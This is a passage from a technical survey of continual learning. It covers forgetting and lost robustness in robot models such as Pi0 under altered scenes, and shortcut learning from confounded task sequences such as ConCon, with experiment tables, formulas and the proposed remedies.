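$$a_{k,k} - \frac{1}{K-k}\sum_{l=k+1}^{K} a_{l,k},$$

the success rate right after the task's own training minus the average over all later stages. A score of 0 means no loss, 1 means total loss of a perfect skill, and a negative score means that the task improved. This is milder than the standard measure. The earlier example of a task that scores 70%, 80%, 60% and 50% has a forgetting of 0.70 − (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.50) / 3, or about 0.07, instead of 0.30.

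The table gives average forgetting over the Spatial, Object and Goal suites for three sizes of replay memory.

| Model | 1,000 frames per task | 100 frames | 10 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Small diffusion policy | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Small transformer | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Small vision transformer | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

With 1,000 stored frames, the large models forgot almost nothing, and with 100 they still forgot far less than the small ones. But their resistance depends on replay. With no stored frames, Pi0 lost 0.70 on the Object suite and GR00T lost 0.75. With elastic weight consolidation, the weight regularisation method that did poorly on the digit pairs, the losses were 0.61 for Pi0 and 0.77 for GR00T.

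A model can also show low forgetting because it had little performance to lose. A version of Pi0 without pretraining forgot nothing with 1,000 stored frames, but its average success rate was 66%, compared with 86% for the pretrained version.

When Liu, Kim and colleagues retrained Pi0 on a task it had forgotten, it returned to its best score in 6–11% of the original number of steps. The small transformer needed between a third and nearly twice the original number. Pi0, which has billions of parameters, showed the same relearning effect that Hetherington and Seidenberg saw in early networks.

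Replay works on physical robots too. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained Pi0.5, a successor to Pi0, on five tasks for one arm and five for two arms, including folding clothes. They scored each attempt from 0 to 100 by how much of the task the robot completed. After plain sequential training, the average score was 31.4 for one arm and 38.3 for two. With replay it was 97.2 for both, compared with 82.6 and 83.2 for joint training with the same amount of computation. They also warn that results on LIBERO may exaggerate resistance to forgetting, because developers often include its demonstrations in pretraining data.

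### The same tasks in altered scenes

In all these tests, the robot repeated its old tasks in the kind of scene it had trained on. For *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 10,030 variants of LIBERO's tasks by altering the conditions in seven ways. The table shows how these changes affected a version of Pi0 that had not learned its tasks one after another.

| Alteration | What changes | Pi0's success (%) |
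|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.2 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 79.6 |
| Sensor noise | Blur and other distortions of the image | 79.4 |
| Background | Texture of the walls or the work surface | 78.5 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a moved target object | 70.4 |
| Instruction | A language model rewrites the wording | 61.0 |
| Camera | Position or direction of the external camera | 15.8 |
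| Robot start | The arm's initial joint angles | 6.6 |

These are domain shifts, since the rule for what to do in a given situation stays the same. But the robot can't always repeat the movements it learned. If the arm starts further to the left, for example, it has to travel further to the right.

So Pi0 was already fragile before continual learning. Fei and colleagues found that several models coped with extra objects on the table but failed when the target object moved, which suggests that they had learned the target's position more than its identity. When the researchers changed the instruction from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to repeat the original movement.

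In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) combined the two benchmarks. They repeated the Pi0 experiment of Liu, Kim and colleagues with the same task order and 1,000 stored frames per task, and saved a copy of the model after each task. They tested each copy on all the tasks it had learned, in the original scenes and under all seven alterations. The table gives success rates from 0 to 1, averaged over the ten tasks, with the altered results also averaged over the seven alterations.

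| Suite | Original scenes: success when just learned | Original scenes: later forgetting | Altered scenes: success when just learned | Altered scenes: later forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.79 | 0.026 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Object | 0.91 | −0.005 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Goal | 0.72 | −0.017 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.56 | −0.036 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The model forgot almost nothing in the original scenes, as in the earlier study, but in the altered scenes it lost most of what it could do.

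The model's success rate was lower in the altered scenes as soon as it finished training on a task, before it learned any others. This drop was 0.27 on Spatial, 0.27 on Object, 0.25 on Goal and 0.38 on LIBERO-10, and any model that generalises imperfectly would show a similar one. The last column measures the further loss from learning later tasks. On Spatial, for example, the success rate on a newly learned task was 79% in the original scenes and 52% in the altered ones. Later training lowered success by another 40 points on average, and it often reached zero after only one or two more tasks.

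The loss for LIBERO-10 looks small because the model had a low success rate in altered scenes even when the tasks were new. As a share of that initial success rate, the loss was 77% for Spatial, 75% for Object and 89% for both Goal and LIBERO-10. These shares are slightly too low because they include the last task in each suite, which the model had no chance to forget.

The first drop was largest overall when the robot's starting position changed (from 0.91 to 0.21 on Object, for example) and smallest when the light changed. But on Spatial and Object, where the model still had scattered successes, they occurred at much the same tasks and training stages whatever the alteration. The average correlation between alterations was 0.73 on Spatial and 0.82 on Object. If the model had simply become bad at handling new camera angles, the camera results should have followed a different pattern. Ruiz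 and colleagues infer that the failures share a cause inside the model.

The robot may have failed in altered scenes partly because it got so little practice on old tasks. Each training batch held eight frames, four of them from storage. By the last task, those four had to cover nine earlier tasks, so each earlier task averaged less than half a frame per batch. That was enough to keep the skill in the original scenes, but it may be too little to preserve the model's behaviour in altered versions of them. Ruiz and colleagues did not test this by varying the size of the memory.

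### A second model with two weights

A model can keep its exact answer to an old input and still change its answer to a slightly different one. Take the model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ again, with weights (1, 0) after the old task. The correct answer is 1 for both the old input, (1, 0), and the altered input, (1, 0.2). The model gets both right because its second weight is zero, so the second number has no effect.

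The model then trains on a new task with input (0, 1) and target 5. The first number in this input is 0, so training changes only $w_2$, which rises until the weights are (1, 5). On the old input the model still outputs 1, so replaying the old example would produce no error to correct, and the measured forgetting is zero. But on the altered input the model now outputs $1 + 0.2 \times 5 = 2$, twice the correct answer.

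In general, if training changes the weights by $\Delta w$, the output on an old input $x$ altered by $\delta$ changes by

$$\Delta w \cdot (x + \delta) = \Delta w \cdot x + \Delta w \cdot \delta.$$

Perfect replay makes the first term zero for every stored $x$, but it does not constrain the second term unless the stored examples vary in the direction $\delta$. In the example, $\Delta w = (0, 5)$ and $\delta = (0, 0.2)$, so the second term is $5 \times 0.2 = 1$.

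In the earlier two-weight example, distillation on new inputs let the answer to the old input drift from 1 to 0.5. Here the model is still right on every input it has trained on, but training on the new task has put weight on a feature that didn't matter for the old one, such as the brightness of the scene. Joint training on the same two examples would also end at (1, 5), so protecting the old example better wouldn't help.

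Adding the altered input to the replay memory would reveal the problem, but this model couldn't solve it. Fitting the old input requires $w_1 = 1$ and fitting the new one requires $w_2 = 5$, so the output on (1, 0.2) must be 2. A network with more parameters could fit all three answers.

### What happened inside Pi0

Ruiz and colleagues used three diagnostics to examine the model's representations after the vision encoder, after the language model has combined images and text, and in the action expert.

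Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two versions of a model represent the same frames. Put the activations of the old version in a matrix $X$ and those of the new version in $Y$, with one row per frame, and subtract each column's average. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if the frames have the same arrangement relative to each other in both versions, and falls towards 0 as the arrangements become unrelated. A lower score means more representation drift. Both versions must see identical frames, so the researchers recorded a run for each task and moved the arm along it while each version processed the images.

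On the original scenes, no part of the model drifted much. The vision encoder was nearly as stable on the altered scenes, with a gap of at most 0.02. The combined representation of images and text drifted slightly but consistently more on the altered scenes, and the action expert drifted the most.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares original and altered scenes within a single version of the model. Each set of scenes gives a cloud of activation vectors. With a function $k$ that is near 1 for similar vectors and near 0 for distant ones, the squared discrepancy is

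$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x, x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y, y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x, y),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ come from the original scenes, and $y$ and $y'$ from the altered ones. If the two clouds coincide, vectors are as similar across the clouds as within them, and the result is 0. The discrepancy was larger for some tasks and training stages than others, and the pattern was similar under all seven alterations, with average correlations of 0.67 to 0.77 between them. This held on Goal and LIBERO-10 too, where success rates were too close to zero to reveal a pattern.

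A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations. Researchers fit the weights to predict a particular quantity, without changing the model. Here, the quantities were the positions of the robot's gripper and of the object it had to move. The usual score, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average position, and negative for worse ones.

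Ruiz and colleagues trained and tested the probes in three combinations. Probes trained and tested on the original scenes predicted the gripper's position well. The same probes failed badly on altered scenes. For the object's position, their median $R^2$ was −1.32 in the combined representation, meaning that the squared errors were more than twice as large as those from guessing the average. In the action expert it was −3.33. New probes trained on altered scenes recovered much of the accuracy. The probes transferred from original to altered scenes were the worst of the three in 96.6% of cases for the gripper and 92.9% for the object.

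So the activations in altered scenes still contained the object's position, but in a form that a readout trained on the original scenes couldn't use. The action expert has the same problem if it has learned to read only the original form. The two-weight model is a crude analogue. The altered input (1, 0.2) still contains everything needed for the correct answer, which weights (1, 0) would produce, but the model now uses weights (1, 5).

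The probes don't establish why success collapsed. The mismatch between original and altered scenes appeared at nearly every task and training stage, apparently including stages when the robot still handled many altered scenes. The mismatch may contribute to the failures, but it doesn't by itself distinguish tasks the model retained from tasks it forgot.

### How far the result reaches

The evidence comes from one model, Pi0, with one random seed and one replay scheme. The spread that Ruiz and colleagues report is across kinds of alteration, so it doesn't show how much the results might vary between training runs. Some combinations of task and alteration had as few as four test scenes. The evidence about representations is correlational, since nobody corrected the misalignment to see whether success came back. The CKA comparison also used recordings from different versions of the model for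 original and altered scenes, so the researchers are cautious about the size of the gap it found.

The experiment also lacks a jointly trained model on the same schedule. The nearest comparison is the Pi0 of Fei and colleagues, which succeeded on 53.6% of all LIBERO-Plus variants. The sequentially trained Pi0 succeeded at about that rate on Spatial, Object and Goal when it had just learned each task, so most of the later collapse probably comes from the sequential training.

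Models that learn from all the demonstrations together, rather than one task after another, can do well on LIBERO-Plus. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model trained only on ordinary LIBERO scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above Pi0.5. Nobody has reported whether these models would stay robust if they learned the tasks in sequence.

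More varied data helps when a model doesn't learn tasks in sequence. Fei and colleagues further trained one model on more than 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes, and its success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting position. The obvious next experiment is to store some altered scenes for replay. According to the formula for the two-weight model, these scenes would constrain the directions that ordinary replay leaves free, provided the network has the capacity to fit them.

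A different training method may also cause less damage. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises a task itself and gets a reward when it succeeds. They changed the model only through small added matrices (LoRA) and stored no old data. Average forgetting on three LIBERO suites was between −2.4 and 1.0 percentage points. Success on tasks kept out of training rose by 3 to 6 points over the sequence, so the model's general ability didn't narrow. Because those tasks were not altered versions of the learned ones, the experiment doesn't directly contradict the Pi0 result. Ruiz and colleagues also used LoRA for much of the model, so the difference is more likely to come from the robot's own practice than from LoRA.

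### An earlier form in image classifiers

Guo, Chen and Yu found a related failure three years earlier, in *Out-of-distribution forgetting* (2023). They slightly altered the training images of one class and tested on clean images, whereas Ruiz and colleagues trained on ordinary scenes and tested on altered ones.

In the main experiment, a network learned the ten MNIST digits one at a time and then had to tell them all apart. In 90% of the training images of the digit 3, the researchers set four pixels in the bottom right corner to a fixed grey value, a change that is easy to overlook. They left the other digits unchanged. The network used orthogonal weight modification, which restricts each update to directions that should not disturb what the network computed for earlier tasks.

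Right after learning the 3s, the network recognised 92.9% of clean 3s, compared with 99.5% for a network trained only on clean images. After learning all ten digits, the first network recognised only 51.9% of the 3s, while the one trained on clean images recognised 89.3%. Accuracy on the other nine digits was almost the same in both. When Guo and colleagues trained a network on all ten digits together, the same grey pixels had a negligible effect.

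They also ran the experiment with seven other methods and on CIFAR-10's colour photographs. The table gives the final accuracy, in per cent, on the affected class, measured on clean test images.

| Dataset and method | Family | Clean training | Altered training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, orthogonal weight modification | Regularisation | 89.3 | 51.9 |
| MNIST, replay | Replay | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| CIFAR-10, orthogonal weight modification | Regularisation | 52.6 | 33.8 |
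| CIFAR-10, adaptive orthogonal projection | Regularisation | 60.1 | 27.7 |
| CIFAR-10, replay | Replay | 54.8 | 46.8 |
| CIFAR-10, DER++ | Replay with stored outputs | 85.2 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-10, CN-DPM | Parameter isolation | 44.8 | 45.9 |

On CIFAR-10, only half of the images were altered for the replay methods, against 90% for the others, so the table cannot be used to rank the methods. For DER++, the difference is also about as large as the variation between runs. Only parameter isolation showed no extra loss, which is expected because its frozen parameters process clean images as they did before. It was also the least accurate method in the table with clean training.

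Guo and colleagues think the network came to rely on the grey pixels because nearly every 3 had them. The continual learning methods then protected that feature but not the shape of the digit. Accuracy on clean 3s dropped most after the network learned 5 and 8, which have similar shapes. The pixels are a confounder, and such shortcuts cause further problems when every task has its own.

They tried to fix this by starting the sequence with an eleventh class of random noise, so that the network would learn to reject images that belong to no digit. With this class added, the network with altered training recognised 85.2% of clean 3s at the end, close to the 86.3% recognised by the network with clean training. They tested the fix with only one method, on MNIST.

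### Stable answers from a changing representation

Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, tested the drawbacks of preventing representations from drifting, which might seem to be the cure for the Pi0 failures. They trained an image network on 20 tasks in sequence, each with five ImageNet classes. They compared plain sequential training, elastic weight consolidation, Learning without Forgetting, and replay with 300 stored images per class. After each task, they recorded how the network represented a fixed set of held-out images from the first task.

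The network retained the old tasks best with replay, but its representation of the first task's images still drifted steadily as it learned more tasks. The later layers drifted faster than the early ones, much as Pi0's action expert drifted more than its vision encoder. With Learning without Forgetting, the representation drifted at an intermediate rate. Elastic weight consolidation with a very strong penalty almost froze the representation, but the network learned the later tasks poorly.

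Si and Qin conclude that methods with comparable retention can reorganise a network's representations quite differently, which accuracy alone doesn't show. The four methods they compared differed in how well they retained old tasks and learned new ones, and Si and Qin describe the comparison as qualitative. They also measured accuracy only on ordinary images, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of reorganisation would do most harm in an altered domain. It does show that representations can drift while performance stays stable, so drift alone doesn't prove that a skill is at risk.

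To separate the effect of drift from that of the method, they added a penalty to the replay network for any change in its representation of the first task's images. Stronger penalties reduced the drift and left accuracy on the first task unchanged, but made the network worse at learning new tasks. Si and Qin leave open whether another way of limiting drift would interfere less with learning new tasks.

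## Tasks that can each be solved by a shortcut: the ConCon dataset

Guo and colleagues added a confounder, grey pixels, to only one class, the digit 3. Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the Truth?*, studied sequences in which every task has its own confounder. They give the example of a biologist whose photographs show huskies only in snow, so a classifier learns to detect snow. The biologist collects pictures of huskies without snow and continues training, but the colleague who supplied the new pictures has put a watermark on all of them. The model might now learn what a husky looks like, or it might learn to detect watermarks instead of snow.

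Busch and colleagues generated a dataset called ConCon. Each image shows four geometric objects, and each object has one of three shapes, two sizes, two materials (metal or rubber) and eight colours. The network must decide whether the image contains a sphere and a small cube. This rule is the same in all three tasks, so a model that learned it once could solve them all. But each task also has a confounder that predicts the answer perfectly. In task 1, every positive image contains a blue object and no negative image does. In task 2 the confounder is a metal object, and in task 3 it is a large object.

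Each task has 3,000 positive and 3,000 negative training images. Busch and colleagues also generated clean images, in which only the true rule separates positive from negative and everything else is random. A network will do well on these only if it has learned the rule instead of relying on confounders.

### The disjoint and strict versions

The dataset has two versions, which differ in whether one task's confounder can appear in another task. The conditions for task 1 are below, and the other tasks follow the same pattern.

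| Task 1 images | Disjoint version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Sphere and small cube, a blue object, nothing metal or large | Sphere and small cube, a blue object, the rest random |
| Negative | No sphere with small cube, nothing blue, metal or large | No sphere with small cube, nothing blue, the rest random |

Write $g$ for the true rule, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ for the three confounders, and $r$ for whatever rule the network learns. In task $t$, every positive image satisfies both $g$ and $c_t$, and every negative image satisfies neither. So a rule that solves the task must give "yes" when both hold and "no" when neither does:

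$$g \wedge c_t \;\Rightarrow\; r \;\Rightarrow\; g \vee c_t,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\Rightarrow$ means "implies". Images that satisfy only one of the two never occur in the task, so $r$ can do anything with them. Both $r = g$ and $r = c_t$ fit perfectly, and a blue object is easier to detect than a particular pair of shapes.

Combining the three tasks in the disjoint version hardly narrows the choice. Every positive image contains exactly one confounder and no negative image contains any, so the learned rule only has to satisfy

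$$g \wedge (\text{exactly one of } c_1, c_2, c_3) \;\Rightarrow\; r \;\Rightarrow\; g \vee c_1 \vee c_2 \vee c_3.$$

The rule "blue or metal or large" gets every training image in all three tasks right without referring to spheres or cubes. If the objects' properties are drawn evenly, more than 99% of clean images contain something blue, metal or large, so the rule gives "yes" to nearly all of them and scores about 50%, no better than guessing.

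In the strict version, the same rule fails on the training data. Take a negative image from task 1 that contains a metal cylinder. "Blue or metal or large" gives "yes", which is wrong. Task 1 forces the network to answer "no" whenever the true pattern and blue are both missing, task 2 does the same for metal, and task 3 for large. Together they require

$$g \wedge (c_1 \vee c_2 \vee c_3) \;\Rightarrow\; r \;\Rightarrow\; g \vee (c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge c_3).$$

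A network that solves every task can now be wrong only on positive images with no confounder, which are very rare, and on negative images that contain all three. A rule such as "sphere and small cube, or else blue and metal and large" would still solve every task. With evenly drawn properties, it would misjudge roughly a third of the clean negative images and score about 82%. But any such rule consists of the true rule plus an extra condition, so Busch and colleagues expect a network to learn the true rule, which is simpler.

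### Results

The experiments used ResNet-18, a standard image network, with five random seeds for each setup. The replay memory held 100 images. In "cumulative" training, the network learned the tasks in order but trained on all the data from earlier tasks as well, so by task 3 it was using the whole dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the end of the sequence.

| Training | Disjoint: task 1 | Disjoint: task 2 | Disjoint: clean | Strict: task 1 | Strict: task 2 | Strict: clean |
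|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 50.0 | 63.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 50.1 | 60.6 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| Replay, 100 images | 100.0 | 99.6 | 50.1 | 54.6 | 59.6 | 51.0 |
| Cumulative | 100.0 | 99.9 | 49.9 | 85.9 | 91.0 | 72.6 |
| Joint | 100.0 | 99.9 | 50.0 | 98.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |

A network trained only on clean images scored 97.0%, so ResNet-18 can learn the rule.

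In the disjoint version, replay with 100 images prevented forgetting almost completely, but accuracy on clean images was still at chance level. The errors followed the expected pattern. After task 1, the network correctly classified about half of the clean positives and half of the clean negatives, which fits a rule based on blue objects. After tasks 2 and 3, it classified almost every clean image as positive.

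In the strict version, joint training came within about a point of the best possible score, even though all its training images came from confounded tasks. Cumulative training used the same images and ended 23 points lower. Busch and colleagues call this "insidious continual confounding" because the confounding appears only when the tasks arrive in sequence. Continual learning researchers usually treat cumulative training as an upper bound on what a sequential method can achieve.

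The cumulative network ended with 99.7% accuracy on its training images but did considerably worse on new images from the same three tasks, so it had overfitted rather than trained too little. This may be because a network that already has a working shortcut can memorise the individual images that contradict it more easily than it can replace the shortcut, but Busch and colleagues leave the cause open.

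The gap was also specific to ResNet-18. A second model, which first lists the properties of each object and then classifies the list, scored 70.8% on clean images after joint training on the strict version and 69.9% after cumulative training. It scored 80.3% when trained directly on clean images. Small-memory replay hurt this model too, with a score of 61.2%.

### Why keeping the decisions loses the evidence

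After task 1, the rules "contains a blue object" and "contains a sphere and a small cube" give the same answer on every image the network has seen. If the network records its answers on those images and later reproduces them, as in distillation, it preserves the old input-output mapping on those images. But the recorded answers fit both rules equally well, so they contain no information about which rule produced them.

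In the strict version, a negative image from task 1 may show a metal object, which is direct evidence against the shortcut in task 2. The network didn't need that detail during task 1, because blue was enough to classify the images. If it keeps only the features it used for task 1, it no longer has this evidence when it trains on task 2. Busch and colleagues point out that the sequence of tasks then looks contradictory to the network, which has learned that blue means "yes" but finds blue objects in task 2 images labelled "no".

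Replay does store whole images, but only 100 of the 6,000 in each task. The network can memorise the labels of those 100 and use the current task's shortcut for all other images. The low scores on old tasks in the strict version, 55% and 60%, suggest that it did this.

*Continual Feature Selection* (Lesort, 2022) describes a more direct problem with weight regularisation. In a network that detects blue objects, the parameters that matter most to the old outputs are the ones that detect blue, so penalising changes to them protects the shortcut. Lesort also questions the common principle in continual learning that no update should raise the error on past tasks. To move from a shortcut to the true rule, a network may have to do worse on old data for a while.

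### Two objections

Joint training also scored 50% on the disjoint version, so learning the tasks in sequence did not cause the failure there. The true rule and "blue or metal or large" both fit all the data perfectly, so no method could choose between them without outside information. The result still shows that a model can have a perfect forgetting score without having learned any of the intended rule.

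Evidence for the claim about continual learning has to come from the strict version, where the methods with small memories also forgot the old tasks. So neither version includes a network that keeps its old tasks perfectly but fails on clean images where joint training succeeds. Cumulative training comes closest, at 8 to 12 points behind joint training on the two old tasks and 23 points behind on clean images. Much of its deficit would therefore not appear in an ordinary forgetting table.

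The other objection is that ConCon is unrealistic. Its images are synthetic, and each confounder is a single object that perfectly predicts the answer. Busch and colleagues chose synthetic images because natural photographs can contain several confounders at once, and an experimenter who removes one may miss the others. They leave real data to future work. The perfect correlation probably matters more than the synthetic images, as an experiment by Lesort suggests.

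### Features that predict the answer in only one task

Lesort distinguishes spurious features, which predict the answer throughout the training data but fail at test time, from local spurious features, which predict the answer within one task but not across all tasks together. For example, if the first task shows only red cars and white bikes, colour separates them until later tasks add white cars and red bikes. By these definitions, blue objects are spurious in disjoint ConCon, where they appear only in positive images, and locally spurious in strict ConCon, where they also appear in negative images of tasks 2 and 3. Joint training can correct a model's reliance on a local spurious feature, but not on one that predicts the answer in all the training data.

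The experiment on correlation strength used CIFAR-10, whose ten classes Lesort regrouped into two (roughly, vehicles and animals). Training images received a small square whose colour indicated the image's class, and the colours changed in each of ten tasks. The test images had no squares. When every training image had a square, all the methods averaged below 70% accuracy, compared with 96.7% for a network trained without squares. Some networks reached a good solution partway through and then lost it. Techniques designed to ignore features that vary between data sources helped somewhat. When at most 75% of the images had a square, the images without one were enough to push the networks towards better features. Those techniques then lost their advantage, and plain sequential training and replay did best.

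Starting from a network pretrained on a different, clean set of photographs largely removed the problem. Lesort warns that this works because the squares are pure noise, which a pretrained network would not have learned to represent.

Lesort also tested whether local spurious features cause losses in performance that researchers usually blame on forgetting. Lesort froze pretrained image networks and trained only a small linear classifier for each of five tasks with different classes, freezing each classifier after its task. Nothing already learned could change, so forgetting was impossible. At the end, Lesort tested the same classifiers twice, first on distinguishing the classes within a single task and then on distinguishing the classes of all five tasks.

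Accuracy fell considerably in the second test. Choosing among more classes is harder in any case, so Lesort also measured the drop for a classifier that selects no features and only compares each image with the average of each class, and found it was much smaller. The linear classifiers had apparently picked features that separate the classes within a task but don't separate them from classes in other tasks. The test involves new classes, not new domains, and the difficulty is the same as when a network must tell 1s from 7s after learning them in different stages. It still shows that some of the accuracy loss in continual learning comes from what the network originally learned. In a shorter version, *Spurious Features in Continual Learning* (2023), Lesort concludes that a model should revisit its representations when new data arrives, since it formed them from a subset of the data.

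### Shortcuts that pass from one task to another

Lee, Jung and Moon (2024), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, studied the same question with photographs. They trained networks on pairs of tasks, one with a strong confounder and one with none, and measured how much the confounder affected the unbiased task. In one dataset, for example, some classes appeared mostly in greyscale and others mostly in colour. To measure bias, they took the test images that the network classified correctly, switched each from colour to greyscale or vice versa, and counted how often the network's answer changed.

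A bias in the first task carried over to the second. With plain sequential training the effect was tiny (11.5% of answers changed, compared with 10.7% when the first task was unbiased). It was larger with continual learning methods and generally grew with stronger protection of old tasks. A bias in the second task also spread back to the first, more so when the method favoured new learning. So the stability-plasticity setting determines the direction in which a shortcut spreads. Over longer sequences, a bias from the first of ten tasks was still measurable after the tenth, and several tasks with the same bias produced a larger effect than one.

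Networks don't always learn to rely on a confounder, however. Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, trained a network on eight groups of classes from CIFAR-100 and then on four new groups, two of which had a magenta patch in the corner of every image. They expected this network to rely on the patch more than a network trained only on the new groups. On the patched classes, the network trained only on the new groups scored 62.8% with the patch and 60.8% when a black square covered it, so the patch helped slightly or not at all. A network trained in sequence with DER++, the replay method that also stores old outputs, scored 60.1% with the patch and 67.6% without it, so the patch lowered its accuracy. The first stage contained no patches, so the network had learned useful features before the shortcut appeared, much as in Lesort's experiment with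 pretraining. Gu and Shi caution that other datasets, networks and patches may give different results.

### Filling the memory with exceptions

If images that break the pattern can correct a shortcut, one remedy is to keep enough of them in the replay memory. Lee and colleagues proposed doing this with group-class balanced greedy sampling. As the tasks arrive, the method stores equal numbers of images for every combination of class and confounder, such as blond men, blond women, and men and women with other hair colours. It can run alongside any continual learning method. After the last task, the system retrains only the network's last layer on the balanced memory.

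The tests used sequences of eight or ten tasks. The images were the colour and greyscale images, celebrity photographs in which hair colour was the answer and gender the confounder, and ImageNet images in which one class per task had added noise. The table shows selected results in per cent. Bias is the share of answers that changed, except for the celebrity photographs, where it is a gap in accuracy between men and women.

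| Images | Method | Accuracy | Bias | Accuracy, rebalanced | Bias, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | Learning without Forgetting | 67.8 | 28.3 | 70.8 | 18.0 |
| Colour or greyscale | Replay | 67.9 | 25.6 | 66.3 | 18.1 |
| Faces | Learning without Forgetting | 95.5 | 29.4 | 94.2 | 23.1 |
| Faces | Elastic weight consolidation | 95.0 | 28.4 | 89.7 | 16.7 |
| Added noise | iCaRL (a replay method) | 36.8 | 34.6 | 41.8 | 12.9 |

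Rebalancing reduced the bias in every row but never removed it. It sometimes lowered accuracy, most clearly for elastic weight consolidation on the faces. Lee and colleagues note that the layers below the last one may remain biased. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) suggests this is likely, because it found that shortcut learning is spread through the whole network. In that study, the early layers contributed mostly by encoding the misleading feature, and the deep layers by losing the useful one.

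The method also requires someone to identify the confounder and label every image with it, and the data must include exceptions to the shortcut. No task in ConCon contains a positive image without its own confounder, so half of the combinations that the method is meant to balance are empty. Busch and colleagues tried the method on ConCon with ResNet-18 and got 50.4% accuracy on clean images after training on the disjoint version and 49.5% after training on the strict one.

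*Towards Unbiased Continual Learning* (Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Learning without Shortcuts, a method that does not need the labels. A network tends to learn the shortcut first, so early in training it makes small errors on images that follow the pattern and large errors on the exceptions. The method trains for five passes through a task's data and then calculates the loss on each training image. It divides the range of losses into equal intervals and reserves the same number of memory slots for each, so the rare images with a high loss get far more slots than they would under random selection. It also groups similar images automatically and gives more weight to groups on which the network does badly.

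Capitani and colleagues built two sequences of eight yes-or-no questions about celebrity faces, such as whether the person is wearing a necklace, with gender as the confounder. A third sequence had four tasks of finding tumours in tissue images, with the source hospital as the confounder. In all three sequences, 95% of the training images followed the misleading pattern. The replay memory held 1,024 images. For each task, they split the test images into groups by answer and confounder. The table gives the accuracy of the worst group, in per cent, averaged over the tasks.

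| Method | Faces, first sequence | Faces, second sequence | Tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 14.9 | 8.1 | 48.5 |
| DER++ | 21.8 | 18.0 | 53.4 |
| Balanced sampling with labels (Lee and colleagues) | 55.7 | 56.6 | 77.6 |
| Learning without Shortcuts | 58.8 | 50.9 | 80.4 |

Ordinary replay barely helped the worst-off groups. Learning without Shortcuts did about as well as the method with labels, but neither did well on the faces, where guessing would score 50%. Much of the gain came from the choice of stored images. When Capitani and colleagues filled the memory at random but kept the rest of their method, worst-group accuracy dropped from 57.0% to 17.9% on the first face sequence and from 80.4% to 55.8% on the tumours.

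The same shortcuts also hurt joint training as the correlation rose from 70% to 90%, so sequential training is only part of the problem here. The method works because 5% of the images contradict the shortcut and the loss can single them out. In ConCon, no images within a task contradict that task's shortcut.

### Storing what the model relied on

Other methods are designed to preserve the reasons for a decision directly. *Remembering for the Right Reasons* (Ebrahimi et al., 2020) introduced a method that stores a saliency map with each replay image and penalises later changes to the map. A saliency map shows which regions of an image most influenced the network's answer. With this method, the maps for photographs of birds stayed more focused on the bird as the network learned new tasks, and the network less often gave the right answer while its map highlighted the wrong region.

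Saha and Roy (2021), in *Saliency Guided Experience Packing for Replay in Continual Learning*, used saliency maps to store only the patches of each image that mattered to the network's prediction. More examples fit in memory as a result, and accuracy improved on three image datasets when the memory was small. This could backfire on a confounded task, because a network that solved ConCon's first task by colour would tend to store the blue objects and discard the sphere and the cube.

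*Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) makes this criticism of saliency methods in general. The stored map comes from the model itself, so if the model was already using a shortcut when the map was saved, the penalty trains it to keep using that shortcut.

Their alternative takes the target from outside the model. A language model lists visual features for each class, such as "curved beak", and a segmentation model called SAM 3 marks where those features appear in each stored image. During later training, the network has to base its answer on the marked regions. The researchers measure this with a technique that divides the network's score for the correct class among the pixels, so that the shares add up to approximately the score. If $f$ is the score and $\rho$ is the fraction that falls on the marked regions,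 the background receives about

$$f\,(1 - \rho).$$

For example, with a score of 10, raising $\rho$ from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the background's share from 4 to 1, unless the score grows. So pushing attention towards the beak should weaken reliance on foliage without a separate penalty. Elisha and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because relevance in real networks adds up to the score only approximately, and they tested it separately. They do keep one map from the model, for the background, but it constrains only the pattern of background relevance, so the total can still shrink.

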